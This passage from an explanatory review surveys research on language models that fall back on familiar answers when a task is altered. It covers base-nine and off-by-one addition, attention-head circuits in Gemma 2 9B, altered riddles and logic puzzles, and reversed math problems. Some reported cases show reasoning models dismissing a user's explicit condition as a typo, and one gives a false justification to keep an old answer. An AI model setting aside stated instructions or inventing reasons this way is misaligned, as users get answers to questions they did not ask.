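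The base-nine prompt states the changed condition, whereas with these pictures the model has to notice it. A wrong count is weaker evidence of how a model handles an explicit rule, because the model may never have detected the extra leg. When the researchers asked some models to double-check or to rely only on the image, accuracy improved only slightly. Examples of altered animals in the prompt did not help, although solved sums helped GPT-4 in base nine.

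People also made errors on the task, scoring between about 45% and 96% under a time limit. Vo and colleagues report that results for GPT-5 and Grok-4, both released in 2025, were similarly poor and biased to those of earlier models. *CounterCount* (2026) continues this line of testing with questions about typical numbers of parts such as ears and wheels. It criticises an earlier benchmark, CDH-Bench, for including ambiguous images and not marking the region of each picture that holds the evidence. Such marks would let researchers test whether changing how a model uses that region also changes its count.

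## Inside the network: a standard sum followed by a correction

When a model answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base nine, the instruction may have had no effect, or the model may have computed the ordinary sum as an intermediate step and then failed to correct it. Researchers can look for the difference in open models, because anyone can read and change their internal numbers while they run. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) did this in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* with a very simple altered task, off-by-one addition.

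The prompt contains solved examples in which every sum is one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and ends with an unsolved sum, 3+3=. The prompt never states the rule, so the model has to infer it. A model that follows the examples answers 7 instead of the familiar 6. The two answers always differ in off-by-one addition, whereas some base-nine sums have the same answer as in base ten.

Ye and colleagues first tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on numbers up to 999. They kept the correct answer to the test sum out of the examples so a model couldn't succeed by copying it. All six models learned the pattern to some extent, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. Meta's Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. Slides for a talk about the same work (Ye, Ren and Jia, 2026) show Llama 3 8B completing 2+2= with 5 after a single example,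 1+1=3.

### Attention heads, logits and path patching

These models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A transformer represents its internal state at each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in them.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then combines information from them in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a high weight. The other main part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, consists of neurons and works on one position at a time.

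After the last layer, the network turns the state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, making a token e^d times as likely as one whose logit is d lower.

Google's Gemma 2 9B, the main model in the study, has 42 layers with 16 heads each, or 672 heads. To find the ones responsible for the extra 1, Ye and colleagues used a technique called path patching:

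1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and on the altered prompt (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=), and save what every head produces.
2. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one head's output with what the same head produced on the ordinary prompt.
3. Let this change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final logits or one later head, and save the destination's new value.
4. Run the altered prompt once more with that value in place, and see how the answer changes.

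If the answer moves from 7 back towards 6, the head contributed to the extra 1 along that path. Replacing a head's output and letting the change spread through the rest of the network would also show that the head matters, but not which connection carries its effect.

The measure of the effect starts from a difference between two logits. For a model M and a prompt x,

F(M, x) = logit of the ordinary answer − logit of the altered answer,

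which for 3+3 is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. If M′ is the model after the replacement, the relative logit difference is

r = [F(M′, altered) − F(M, altered)] / [F(M, altered) − F(M, ordinary)].

The numerator is how far the replacement moves the model towards the ordinary answer. The denominator is minus the full distance between the two prompts. A replacement with no effect has r = 0, and one that makes the model favour 6 as strongly as it does on the ordinary prompt has r = −100%.

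In one of the study's evaluations, F averaged 7.17 on the ordinary prompt and −1.26 on the altered one, a difference of 8.43. A value of −1.26 means that 7 is about three and a half times as likely as 6. A replacement that raised F from −1.26 to 1.02 would have r = −27%, the value Ye and colleagues report for head 7 in layer 39.

### The circuit in Gemma 2 9B

Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 backwards from the output. Ten heads directly changed the final logits by more than 2% on this measure. The researchers then traced back from some of those heads to the earlier heads that feed them, and continued until no further heads had a significant effect. The heads they found form a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour.

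| Group | Heads | Layers | Attends to | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29–38 | The "=" just before each example's answer | Record the mismatch in the examples |
| Function induction heads | 6 | 25–39 | The answers in the examples, from the last "=" | Bring the "+1" to the new sum |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40–41 | Mainly the current token | Settle the output |

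In the proposed explanation of the running example, the earlier layers have computed the ordinary sum, 2, at the "=" in 1+1=. At the next token, the printed answer 3, the previous-token heads attend back to the "=", so the position of the 3 now holds information about both the ordinary sum and the printed answer. At the last "=", after 3+3, the network has computed 6. The function induction heads attend from there to the examples' answers and add the difference, +1, to the internal state. The consolidation heads then process the result in the last two layers.

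The function induction heads are named after induction heads, which copy tokens from earlier in a text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this copying in two steps. When A is followed by B, one head stores at B the fact that A came before it. When A appears again, a second head uses this to find B and predict it. The heads in Gemma retrieve an operation instead of a fixed token, so the result depends on the new sum.

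The best evidence that the ordinary sum comes first is a test that converts the internal state after each layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. On both the ordinary and altered prompts, the logits for the two answers began to diverge notably only after layer 25. On the altered prompt, the difference between them then dropped sharply after layer 38, which fits the strong effect of two function induction heads in layer 39.

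### Removing the correction

Ye and colleagues then disabled, or ablated, the six function induction heads by replacing their outputs on the altered prompt with their outputs on the matching ordinary prompt. With 16 examples in the prompt, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. With the six heads ablated, it gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Ablating six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

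The researchers got the same results when they set the six heads' outputs to zero as when they replaced them with outputs from a prompt in which ordinary addition was correct. The replacement could have inserted support for the ordinary sum as well as removing the +1, because in ordinary addition the heads together raise the logit of the correct sum and lower that of the number below it. Setting the outputs to zero inserts nothing, so the ordinary sum must come from elsewhere in the network, and the six heads are necessary for changing it.

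The opposite test adds the correction to a prompt that doesn't call for it. After the prompt "2=2, 3=", a model should answer 3. Adding the outputs of nine function induction heads from an off-by-one prompt, the original six and three with weaker effects, made 4 more likely. The heads add one only in combination. For a draft x, one head raises the logit of x + 1, another raises the logits of all digits greater than x, and others lower the logit of x or x − 1.

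When Ye and colleagues changed the offset in the examples to −2, −1 or +2, the contributions of some heads changed with it, while other heads lowered the logit of x in every case. The mechanism can therefore apply more than one correction, but accuracy was lower for offsets further from zero.

### Gaps in the explanation

The circuit is incomplete. When Ye and colleagues disabled the components outside it, F on the altered prompt was 0.56. They report this as recovering 78.4% of the model's behaviour, because F fell by 6.61 from its value on the ordinary prompt, compared with 8.43 in the full model. However, 0.56 is positive, so the circuit on its own still slightly favours 6 over 7 on average. Adding six more heads raised the recovered share to 89%, which puts F at about −0.3, slightly favouring 7.

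The proposed link from previous-token heads to function induction heads also can't hold for all of the function induction heads. A head can only use the output of earlier layers, and one of the six is in layer 25, before all eight previous-token heads. Any information it gets from the examples must come through components outside the circuit.

The role of the consolidation heads is also unclear, and Ye and colleagues say their understanding of these heads is limited. When the researchers added the heads' outputs to the "2=2, 3=" prompt, the combined effect favoured the unaltered answer, 3, and worked against the +1. The idea that these heads settle the output is a guess based on their position in the last two layers and their opposing effects.

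The experiment's conditions limit the finding further. To save computation, the researchers searched for the circuit using prompts with four examples, where the model gave the off-by-one answer only 33% of the time, but they measured the effect of ablation with 16 examples. Both the search and the ablation test used numbers from 0 to 9, so each answer was a single digit and the network never had to carry. In a separate test, Gemma 2 9B was more accurate when the correct answer appeared among the examples, which suggests that it sometimes copies the answer instead of adding 1.

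The researchers found the same three groups of heads in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B as in Gemma, although the consolidation heads were less distinct in Mistral. Ablating the function induction heads returned all three models to ordinary addition. In Llama 2, the oldest of the models, the combined correction was closer to +2 than +1, which may explain why the model got only 6% of off-by-one sums right with numbers from 0 to 9. All the models analyzed have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the evidence doesn't extend to much larger ones or to rules stated as instructions.

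### Shifted letters

The same heads contribute to tasks without numbers. In the Caesar cipher test, 16 examples each shift a single letter two places, such as c to e and x to z, while the comparison prompt leaves each letter unchanged. Ablating the six function induction heads left Gemma's accuracy at 36%, and also ablating the three weaker heads reduced it to 0%. On multiple-choice questions whose examples give the letter after the correct option, accuracy was 12% with the six heads ablated and near zero with all nine ablated. Ye and colleagues suggest that the three additional heads specialise in letters.

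Gemma did well only on shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. When GPT-4 decoded whole sentences, it was also best on shifts of 1, 3 and 13. The heads may be able to carry some shifts forward without providing a procedure that works for any shift.

### The correction in base eight

Base-eight addition is also an ordinary sum plus a correction. By the carry rule given earlier, the correction is +2 if the units column carries and 0 if it doesn't.

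Ye and colleagues gave 32 examples of base-eight sums to Gemma without naming the base. They used only sums whose answers have two digits in both base eight and base ten, so the left-hand column never carries. They grouped the test sums by the total of the units column and tested 100 from each group. The table shows the answer counts.

| Units total | Example | Base-ten sum | Base-eight sum | Correct | Base-ten sum given by mistake | Other wrong answer |
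|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93 | – | 7 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16 | 68 | 16 |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14 | 83 | 3 |

These counts allow the calculation that the 2023 base tests left out. Gemma gave the base-ten answer on 151 of the 200 sums with a carry, an intrusion rate of 75.5%. It made 170 mistakes on those sums, so the intrusion share was about 89%. Slips can't explain much of this. When the units total is 8 or 9, the correct answer and the base-ten answer differ in both digits, so a single wrong digit can't turn one into the other, yet 68 of the 84 wrong answers in that group were base-ten sums.

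When the researchers ablated the six function induction heads, Gemma gave the base-ten sum for all 300 problems, so the heads were responsible for its few corrections. With the heads intact, it got 123 of the 300 right, while ordinary addition would get 100. Ye and colleagues conclude that accuracy can hide a shortcut, and that researchers should also check how a model works internally.

They explain the errors as a failure to learn a condition. Gemma sometimes adds 2 when there is no carry, but far more often leaves the ordinary sum unchanged when there is one. The condition is difficult because it depends on the numbers being added, not just on their ordinary sum. For example, 21 + 20 and 25 + 16 are both 41 in base ten, but in base eight the first is still 41 and the second is 43. Adding one to a draft of 6 doesn't require knowing which numbers were added.

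Gemma's errors show that it used the condition to a small extent. It writes a number one digit at a time, so for 13 + 35 it has to change the tens digit from 4 to 5 before it writes the units digit. It made this change in 32 of the 100 sums with a units total of 8 or 9, and in only one of the 200 others. In half of those 32, it then left the units digit unchanged. It changed the units digit less selectively, 14 to 16 times in each group that needed the change and six times in the group that didn't.

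The examples also contained little evidence of the rule. If the researchers drew the numbers at random, about 64% of the sums they kept have no carry and look like ordinary addition, so only 11 or 12 of the 32 examples would differ from it. The base-ten answers are therefore weaker evidence that the model failed to follow an instruction than if the prompt had named the base.

Ye and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models may treat base-eight addition as "adding 22 to the sum". This correction is right only when both columns carry. The off-by-one mechanism could easily apply a constant like this.

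### What produces the ordinary sum

The off-by-one study explains the correction but not how the model computes the standard sum. Nikankin and colleagues, whose "bag of heuristics" appeared earlier as one kind of stored routine, studied that computation in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching. Like path patching, it replaces part of one run with the corresponding part of another, but it lets the change spread through the rest of the network.

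In a problem such as 226 − 68, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLPs in the middle and late layers then produce the answer. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read the answer from the internal state, succeeded only from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to reproduce the calculation.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Removing all the neurons that follow one kind of rule lowered accuracy on problems the rule applies to by an average of 29 points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because several unrelated rules contribute to each answer.

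Rules like these lead to base-ten answers unless another part of the network changes their inputs or corrects their output. Nikankin and colleagues gave the models only ordinary arithmetic problems, with no instruction about a base, so their results don't show whether any of these neurons would respond to such an instruction. They also note that the models they studied can store several digits in one token. Llama 3 reads 226 as one token, and a model that reads digits separately might calculate differently.

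Levy and Geva studied how models represent numbers. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B numerals from 1 to 2000 and trained probes to recover each digit. The probes treat a digit as a position on a circle, with as many positions as the base has digits. In base ten, the probes recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. The rates were 7% and 8% in base nine, and 6% and 5% in base eight.

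Base five was an exception, with 67% and 72%. Five divides ten, so the last decimal digit of a number determines its last base-five digit. The same is true of base two, but there the probes got only 16% and 13%, perhaps because they had to recover up to eleven digits at once.

To test whether the model uses these representations, Levy and Geva changed one digit of a number by five inside Llama and asked for the number plus zero. Changing the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. The output matched the changed number exactly in 10% to 15% of cases, while a random number would be right 0.1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but they are probably not the only way the model stores a number.

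Storing separate decimal digits is compatible with base nine, since the numeral 27 has the digits 2 and 7 in either base and column addition in base nine needs exactly those digits. The difficulty is in the addition. On a circle of ten positions, moving two steps on from 7 leads to 9, but in base nine it should lead to 0 and a carry. Levy and Geva gave the models numerals without an instruction about the base, so their probes show only the default representation.

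*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for different digit positions and confirms their effects by intervening on them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) offers evidence that the base-ten form comes from the numerals in the training data. It compares models trained on six-digit addition in different bases. Probes could perfectly recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 in the base-ten model, and by 3, 5 and 15 in the base-fifteen model. Probes on a base-sixteen model did no better than random guessing. The paper's explanation is that 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor above 1 (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), while 16 doesn't.

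### Base-ten addition in questions about months

Models also compute an ordinary sum and then convert it when the question has not been altered. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle, and counting around that circle would also give the answer.

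The researchers showed this by moving part of the internal state from one prompt to another. When they moved the state for 6+8= into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

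For additions of up to one full cycle, the model got 82% of questions about months right, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most of its errors were on questions that need the conversion because they pass the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. It also failed on some longer additions, such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues moved the state for such failed questions into ordinary sums, the correct total (30 in this case) appeared in 63% of attempts, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the result.

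The conversion may depend on the calendar words. Llama 3.1 8B could not reliably do the same arithmetic when asked explicitly for a remainder after division by 7, 12 or 24. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the conversion works and studied only this model.

### Networks that learn to use the rule

A small experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that varying the rule in training isn't enough to make a network follow it. They trained a three-layer transformer on sums up to 99 + 99, with five examples in each prompt. Half of the prompts used ordinary addition and half off-by-one addition. The network scored 53.7% on ordinary sums and 42.3% on off-by-one sums, about what it would get by choosing between the rules at random. When they trained it on ordinary and off-by-two addition instead, it scored 75.7% on off-by-one addition, which it had never seen, but only 16.0% and 10.6% on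 the tasks it was trained on, apparently because it had averaged the two rules. Ye and colleagues call the study preliminary and leave open whether a different mix or order of training data would work.

Darade and Thorat (2026, *Represented Is Not Computed*) got much better results when the base was an explicit input. They trained ten-layer transformers to report a single digit of a number in a given base, for numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. For the number 81, base nine and the third position from the right, the answer is 1, because 81 is 100 in base nine. On combinations of number and base that were not in the training data, the networks were right 99.83% of the time. A transformer can therefore learn to use the base as an input, at least within its training range. Darade and Thorat caution that this does not prove the method extends to numbers and bases beyond that range,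 and their task is converting numbers, not adding them.

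## Altered puzzles and step-by-step reasoning

Gemma had to correct its base-ten sum inside the network, before it wrote a digit. A model that writes out its steps can restate the rule, apply it and check the result. The 2023 addition tests were inconclusive about whether this prevents intrusion errors, since step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4 in base nine and hurt it in base eight. Altered riddles and puzzles can be examined more closely, because researchers have published some of the reasoning behind the wrong answers.

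### Remembered answers and stored methods

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses a riddle in which two fathers and two sons catch three fish, which is enough for one each. The explanation is that there are only three people: a grandfather, a father and a son. If they catch four fish instead, there is nothing to explain, because two fathers and two sons can be four people. A model that still answers "a grandfather, a father and a son" has given the familiar answer where it is wrong.

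A model could give the familiar answer to an altered riddle because it remembers that one riddle, without having a routine for that kind of task. An intrusion error on a famous riddle is therefore good evidence that the model remembers the riddle, but weak evidence about how it reasons in general. There is also only one fishing riddle to test, while a tester can draw thousands of base-nine sums.

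Some classic puzzles are closer to arithmetic because they come with a method. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a newborn pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. A model could have stored this rule as a routine that gives the answer for any month. A model may also have a more general tendency to look for a trick in anything phrased like a riddle, whether or not it has memorized an answer.

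### Word-for-word memory of riddles

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal reading gave the correct answer. They asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, requesting one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models averaged 84.9% accuracy on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones.

To find out which riddles the models remembered, the researchers gave them the first 40% of the words of each genuine riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The table shows the percentage of continuations that nearly matched the original text, next to each model's percentage accuracy.

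| Model | Riddles continued almost word for word | Accuracy, genuine | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
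| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

Models that remembered more riddles did better on the genuine ones. Among individual riddles, when a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. For a model with average accuracy on altered riddles, this corresponds to a drop from about 51% to about 44%. The effect is modest, but it links errors on an altered question to memory of the original, which a drop in average accuracy can't do.

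A model that remembers the original riddles can still solve altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered ones right. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model ran in a thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before answering. However, they switched this mode off explicitly only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons by default, unrecorded reasoning steps may have contributed to its score. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 47%, so if it also reasons by default, this would not be the whole explanation.

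Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from what the researchers call inventive reasoning, meaning that the model looked for a trick or a non-literal meaning. This figure combines remembered answers with newly invented tricks, so it is not the share of errors in which the model gave the familiar answer. For example, one altered riddle asks what has keys and can open locks, and the expected answer is a locksmith or anyone else with keys. "A piano" would be the familiar answer, but a newly invented pun would also count as inventive.

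The researchers also tested 100 adults, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles in writing with no time limit. Unlike the models, people did better on the altered riddles (80.5% correct) than on the genuine ones (50.5%). They looked for a trick in only 11.6% of their answers to altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people choose a strategy based on what a question requires, while models respond to how the question looks.

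The comparison between people and models is imperfect because the researchers discarded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle. That made sense for measuring how well people solve riddles, but most of the remaining participants had no remembered answer that could interfere. A fairer test would give the altered version to people who know the original by heart. Still, the human scores show that the altered riddles are easy to solve without such a memory, so most of the models' errors can't be due to difficulty.

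### Classic logic puzzles

The models in the riddle test gave only a one-sentence explanation, but in *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models to reason step by step through logic puzzles. They wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles by hand, changing a constraint or a number so that the answer changed too. "Phantom recall" is their name for a confident return to a memorised solution that no longer fits.

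They describe accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%. The five open models, all fairly small, scored between 22.1% (Mistral 7B) and 49.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that phantom recall and over-elaboration dominate the errors, but they don't count how many wrong answers were stock solutions. Their detailed error analysis instead classifies individual steps, for example as unsupported assumptions or as errors carried over from an earlier step. Not every wrong answer is a stock solution. In one variant, a man can escape once he has four litres of water, and one of his jugs already holds four litres, so he needs no pours. A model that answers "one" is wrong, but it hasn't given the classic solution, which takes several pours.

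Some intended answers are also hard to guess. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. The graders reject "the river is frozen", which is reasonable for a hot day, but a solver could miss the joke even without remembering another version of the puzzle. Variants like this may account for part of the fall from near-perfect accuracy.

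The researchers then tried a longer prompt. It told the model to read the problem twice, list what the problem states, solve it and check the answer against the question, without using memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations that the problem doesn't mention. Accuracy rose in all five open models, by 4.7 points for Llama 3.1 and 10.1 points for InternLM, and by about 10% in the commercial models. With this prompt, the best open model still got 43.6% of the variants wrong. Either the models couldn't tell when they were relying on a remembered solution, or many of their errors had another cause.

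### Conditions that models read and set aside

Different mistakes can lead to the same wrong answer, and written steps may show which one occurred. The table gives invented examples for 27 + 62 in base nine, all with the final answer 89.

| Failure | What the written steps would contain |
|---|---|
| Misreading the condition | Ordinary addition, with no mention of base nine |
| Dismissing the condition | A mention of base nine, then a decision that the user must have meant base ten |
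| Overriding the right answer | A correct sum of 100, then a "check" in base ten and a switch to 89 |

A clearer prompt could help with the first failure, misreading the condition, but might not help a model that has already understood it. A comprehension check can detect misreading but not the other two failures.

One altered puzzle in *PHANTOM RECALL* has three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that at least two meet is 3/4, because they avoid each other only if all three go the same way. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the chance of a meeting is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. In one of the printed solutions, the model states that it interprets the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so it had read the condition and replaced it. The phrase is odd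 enough that a careful person might also suspect a mistake.

Another printed error involves a condemned man who must choose between a room on fire, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the familiar version, the lions haven't eaten for three years and are dead. The model chose the lions, with the false explanation that they could not survive three days without food or water. This explanation kept the altered "three days" but changed the facts about lions to fit the old answer.

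*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of a model dismissing a condition. The paper changes Fibonacci's problem so that the rabbits are permanently infertile, which means the population stays constant. A model without extended reasoning gave this answer. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning, rejected it as trivial and decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile. Newborn rabbits in the classic problem are also infertile for a time, so this reading turned the altered problem back into the original, and the model calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

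In a second example, the prompt states that the problem is not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

To measure how common this is, Jang and colleagues wrote 80 altered puzzles based on ten classic ones and sampled 16 answers to each. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judge whether the reasoning had taken in the condition. If p is 1 for an answer that passes this check and 0 for one that fails, their main score is

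(number of correct answers with p = 1) / (number of answers with p = 1).

This is accuracy among the answers in which the model recognized the condition. It is similar to scoring a base-nine sum only when the model has passed the comprehension check, except that the check here applies to the answer itself, not to a separate question.

Four of the models they tested have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, so the same model can be compared with and without it. The table gives percentages for the altered puzzles.

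| Model | Took in the condition, thinking off | Took in the condition, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 96.3 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2 | 97.4 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 | 79.7 | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 | 94.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

With thinking on, the Qwen3 models took in the condition more often but answered correctly far less often. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy among answers that passed the check was 38.3% with thinking and 74.3% without. So with thinking, the model took in the condition but still answered wrongly in about 59% of all its answers, compared with about 22% without thinking. Misreading can explain only a small part of the failures with thinking on.

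However, the check is lenient. GPT-4o-mini judged whether any part of the early reasoning resembled any step of the correct solution, so an answer can pass even if the model has a weak grasp of the condition. The 80 questions are also based on only ten puzzles, so doing badly on one puzzle could lower a model's score by several points.

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the reasoning of models that disregard a condition. Some models kept reinterpreting the question until it meant something else, and some assumed it contained a typing or translation error. Others attended to only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part.

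Suspecting an error is sometimes reasonable, since people do misquote famous puzzles. A user who asks how many rabbits there will be after a year probably expects more than there were at the start. Jang and colleagues tested whether this suspicion explains the models' failures, using a second set of questions made from altered competition mathematics problems. They added hints that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow the instructions as written. On the altered problems from AIME, an American high-school contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the hint. The margins of error are about seven points, so suspecting typing errors probably explains some of the failures, but not most of them.

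The mathematics results need some caution because the answer key has mistakes. One sample problem is to find all x that satisfy (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key lists x = 3 and x = −1, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero. An exact-match grader would mark the correct answer, x = 3, as wrong.

### More reasoning on altered problems

Jang and colleagues also interrupted Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, inserting a sentence to tell the model that time was limited and it had to answer now. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, while accuracy on the original ones fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. With limits of 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, accuracy on the altered problems was 39.7% and 36.0%. With more time, the model apparently moved away from its first reading of the altered problems and did worse. But the alterations often make a problem simpler, so many of them may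 also need only a short solution.

The researchers tracked this drift by comparing each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. They called a paragraph contaminated if it was closer to the original solution. Accuracy hardly changed while fewer than about 40% of paragraphs were contaminated, so a model can consider the familiar solution, discard it and still answer correctly. Above that level, accuracy fell sharply. When the final answer was wrong, the share of contaminated paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on.

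More reasoning didn't hurt every model. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 26.5% of altered problems from MATH500, another set of competition questions, at its low reasoning-effort setting and 38.5% at its high setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the altered puzzles with and without thinking.

*PHANTOM RECALL* found the opposite of the Qwen3 results. It compared a "thinking" model with a "non-thinking" one from each of three companies, and the thinking model did better in every pair. The table shows how many of the 149 variants each model solved.

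| Thinking model / other model | Both right | Only the thinking model right | Only the other model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 / GPT-4o | 41 | 48 | 3 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 33 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 / Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 37 | 25 | 43 |

These pairs consist of different models, and the thinking model is usually newer or larger, so its advantage may come from something other than written reasoning. Jang and colleagues provide better evidence about reasoning itself because they compare the same model in two modes, but they cover only four models, two of them from the same family. Together, the results suggest that longer reasoning doesn't reliably prevent or cause intrusions, and that its effect seems to depend on how developers trained the model. The results for reasoning models on sums written as words were similarly mixed.

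The models in all these on/off comparisons date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested only on the riddles, and that test, by its own description, measured answers without thinking. So the 59% figure for Qwen3-32B does not show how often current reasoning models disregard a condition.

### Returning to the original answer

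In the rabbit example, the model dismisses a condition before it calculates anything. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that finds the right answer and then abandons it. Their method reverses a math problem, so that the original answer becomes a given and one of the original numbers becomes the unknown. Suppose a problem says that a box holds 27 red pens and 62 blue ones and asks for the total, which is 89. The reversed problem would say that the box holds 89 pens, 62 of them blue, and ask how many are red. Zhao and colleagues use the term "answer anchoring" for a model's return to the original answer, in this case 89.

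In the printed example, the original answer was 20 and the correct answer to the reversed problem was −1. The model calculated 100 − 101 = −1. It then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20, and gave 20 as its answer. The point about feet is understandable, but 100 − |−1| is 99, so only the original answer explains why the model wrote 20.

The source of the 20 is less clear. The model may have remembered the original problem from training, as Zhao and colleagues interpret such cases, though they call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. But the reversed problem states the original answer as a fact, so the model could also have copied 20 from the prompt. The base-nine task doesn't have this ambiguity, because the prompt for 27 + 62 doesn't contain 89.

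The researchers tested 20 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on reversed problems from six collections. The table gives the percentage of all answers that matched the original answer. The last column gives this percentage for only the problems that a model solved in the original form but not in the reversed one.

| Collection | Year | Original answer returned, all answers | Original answer returned, among these failures |
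|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 2021 | 1.4 | – |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 2021 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| MGSM (school problems in 11 languages) | 2022 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 3.7, by language |
| AIME 2024 | 2024 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 2025 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| AgentCoMa (arithmetic with common sense) | 2026 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Models therefore rarely gave the original answer. Even on problems that a model had solved in their original form, more than 96% of the wrong answers differed from the original answer. By comparison, about 89% of Gemma's mistakes on base-eight sums were familiar answers. Models may give the familiar answer less often on reversed problems because the question is visibly different, whereas a base-eight sum looks like an ordinary one.

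Zhao and colleagues note that models returned the original answer less often on newer collections, which they had less chance to see in training. The third column supports this, but the last column doesn't, since the share is higher for AIME 2025 than for AIME 2024. Each AIME set has only 28 usable problems, so neither difference means much. The AgentCoMa figure in the last column is also doubtful, because the same breakdown gives an accuracy of 1.6% on the original AgentCoMa problems, while the main results range from 11% to 75%.

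The wording of the question mattered more than its age. A cruder version of the GSM8K test kept the original question and added a second one about the hidden number. Models then returned the original answer 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the rewritten problems. Many of these models had probably answered the wrong question, which is more like misreading than recalling a memorized answer.

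### Early guesses and later reasoning

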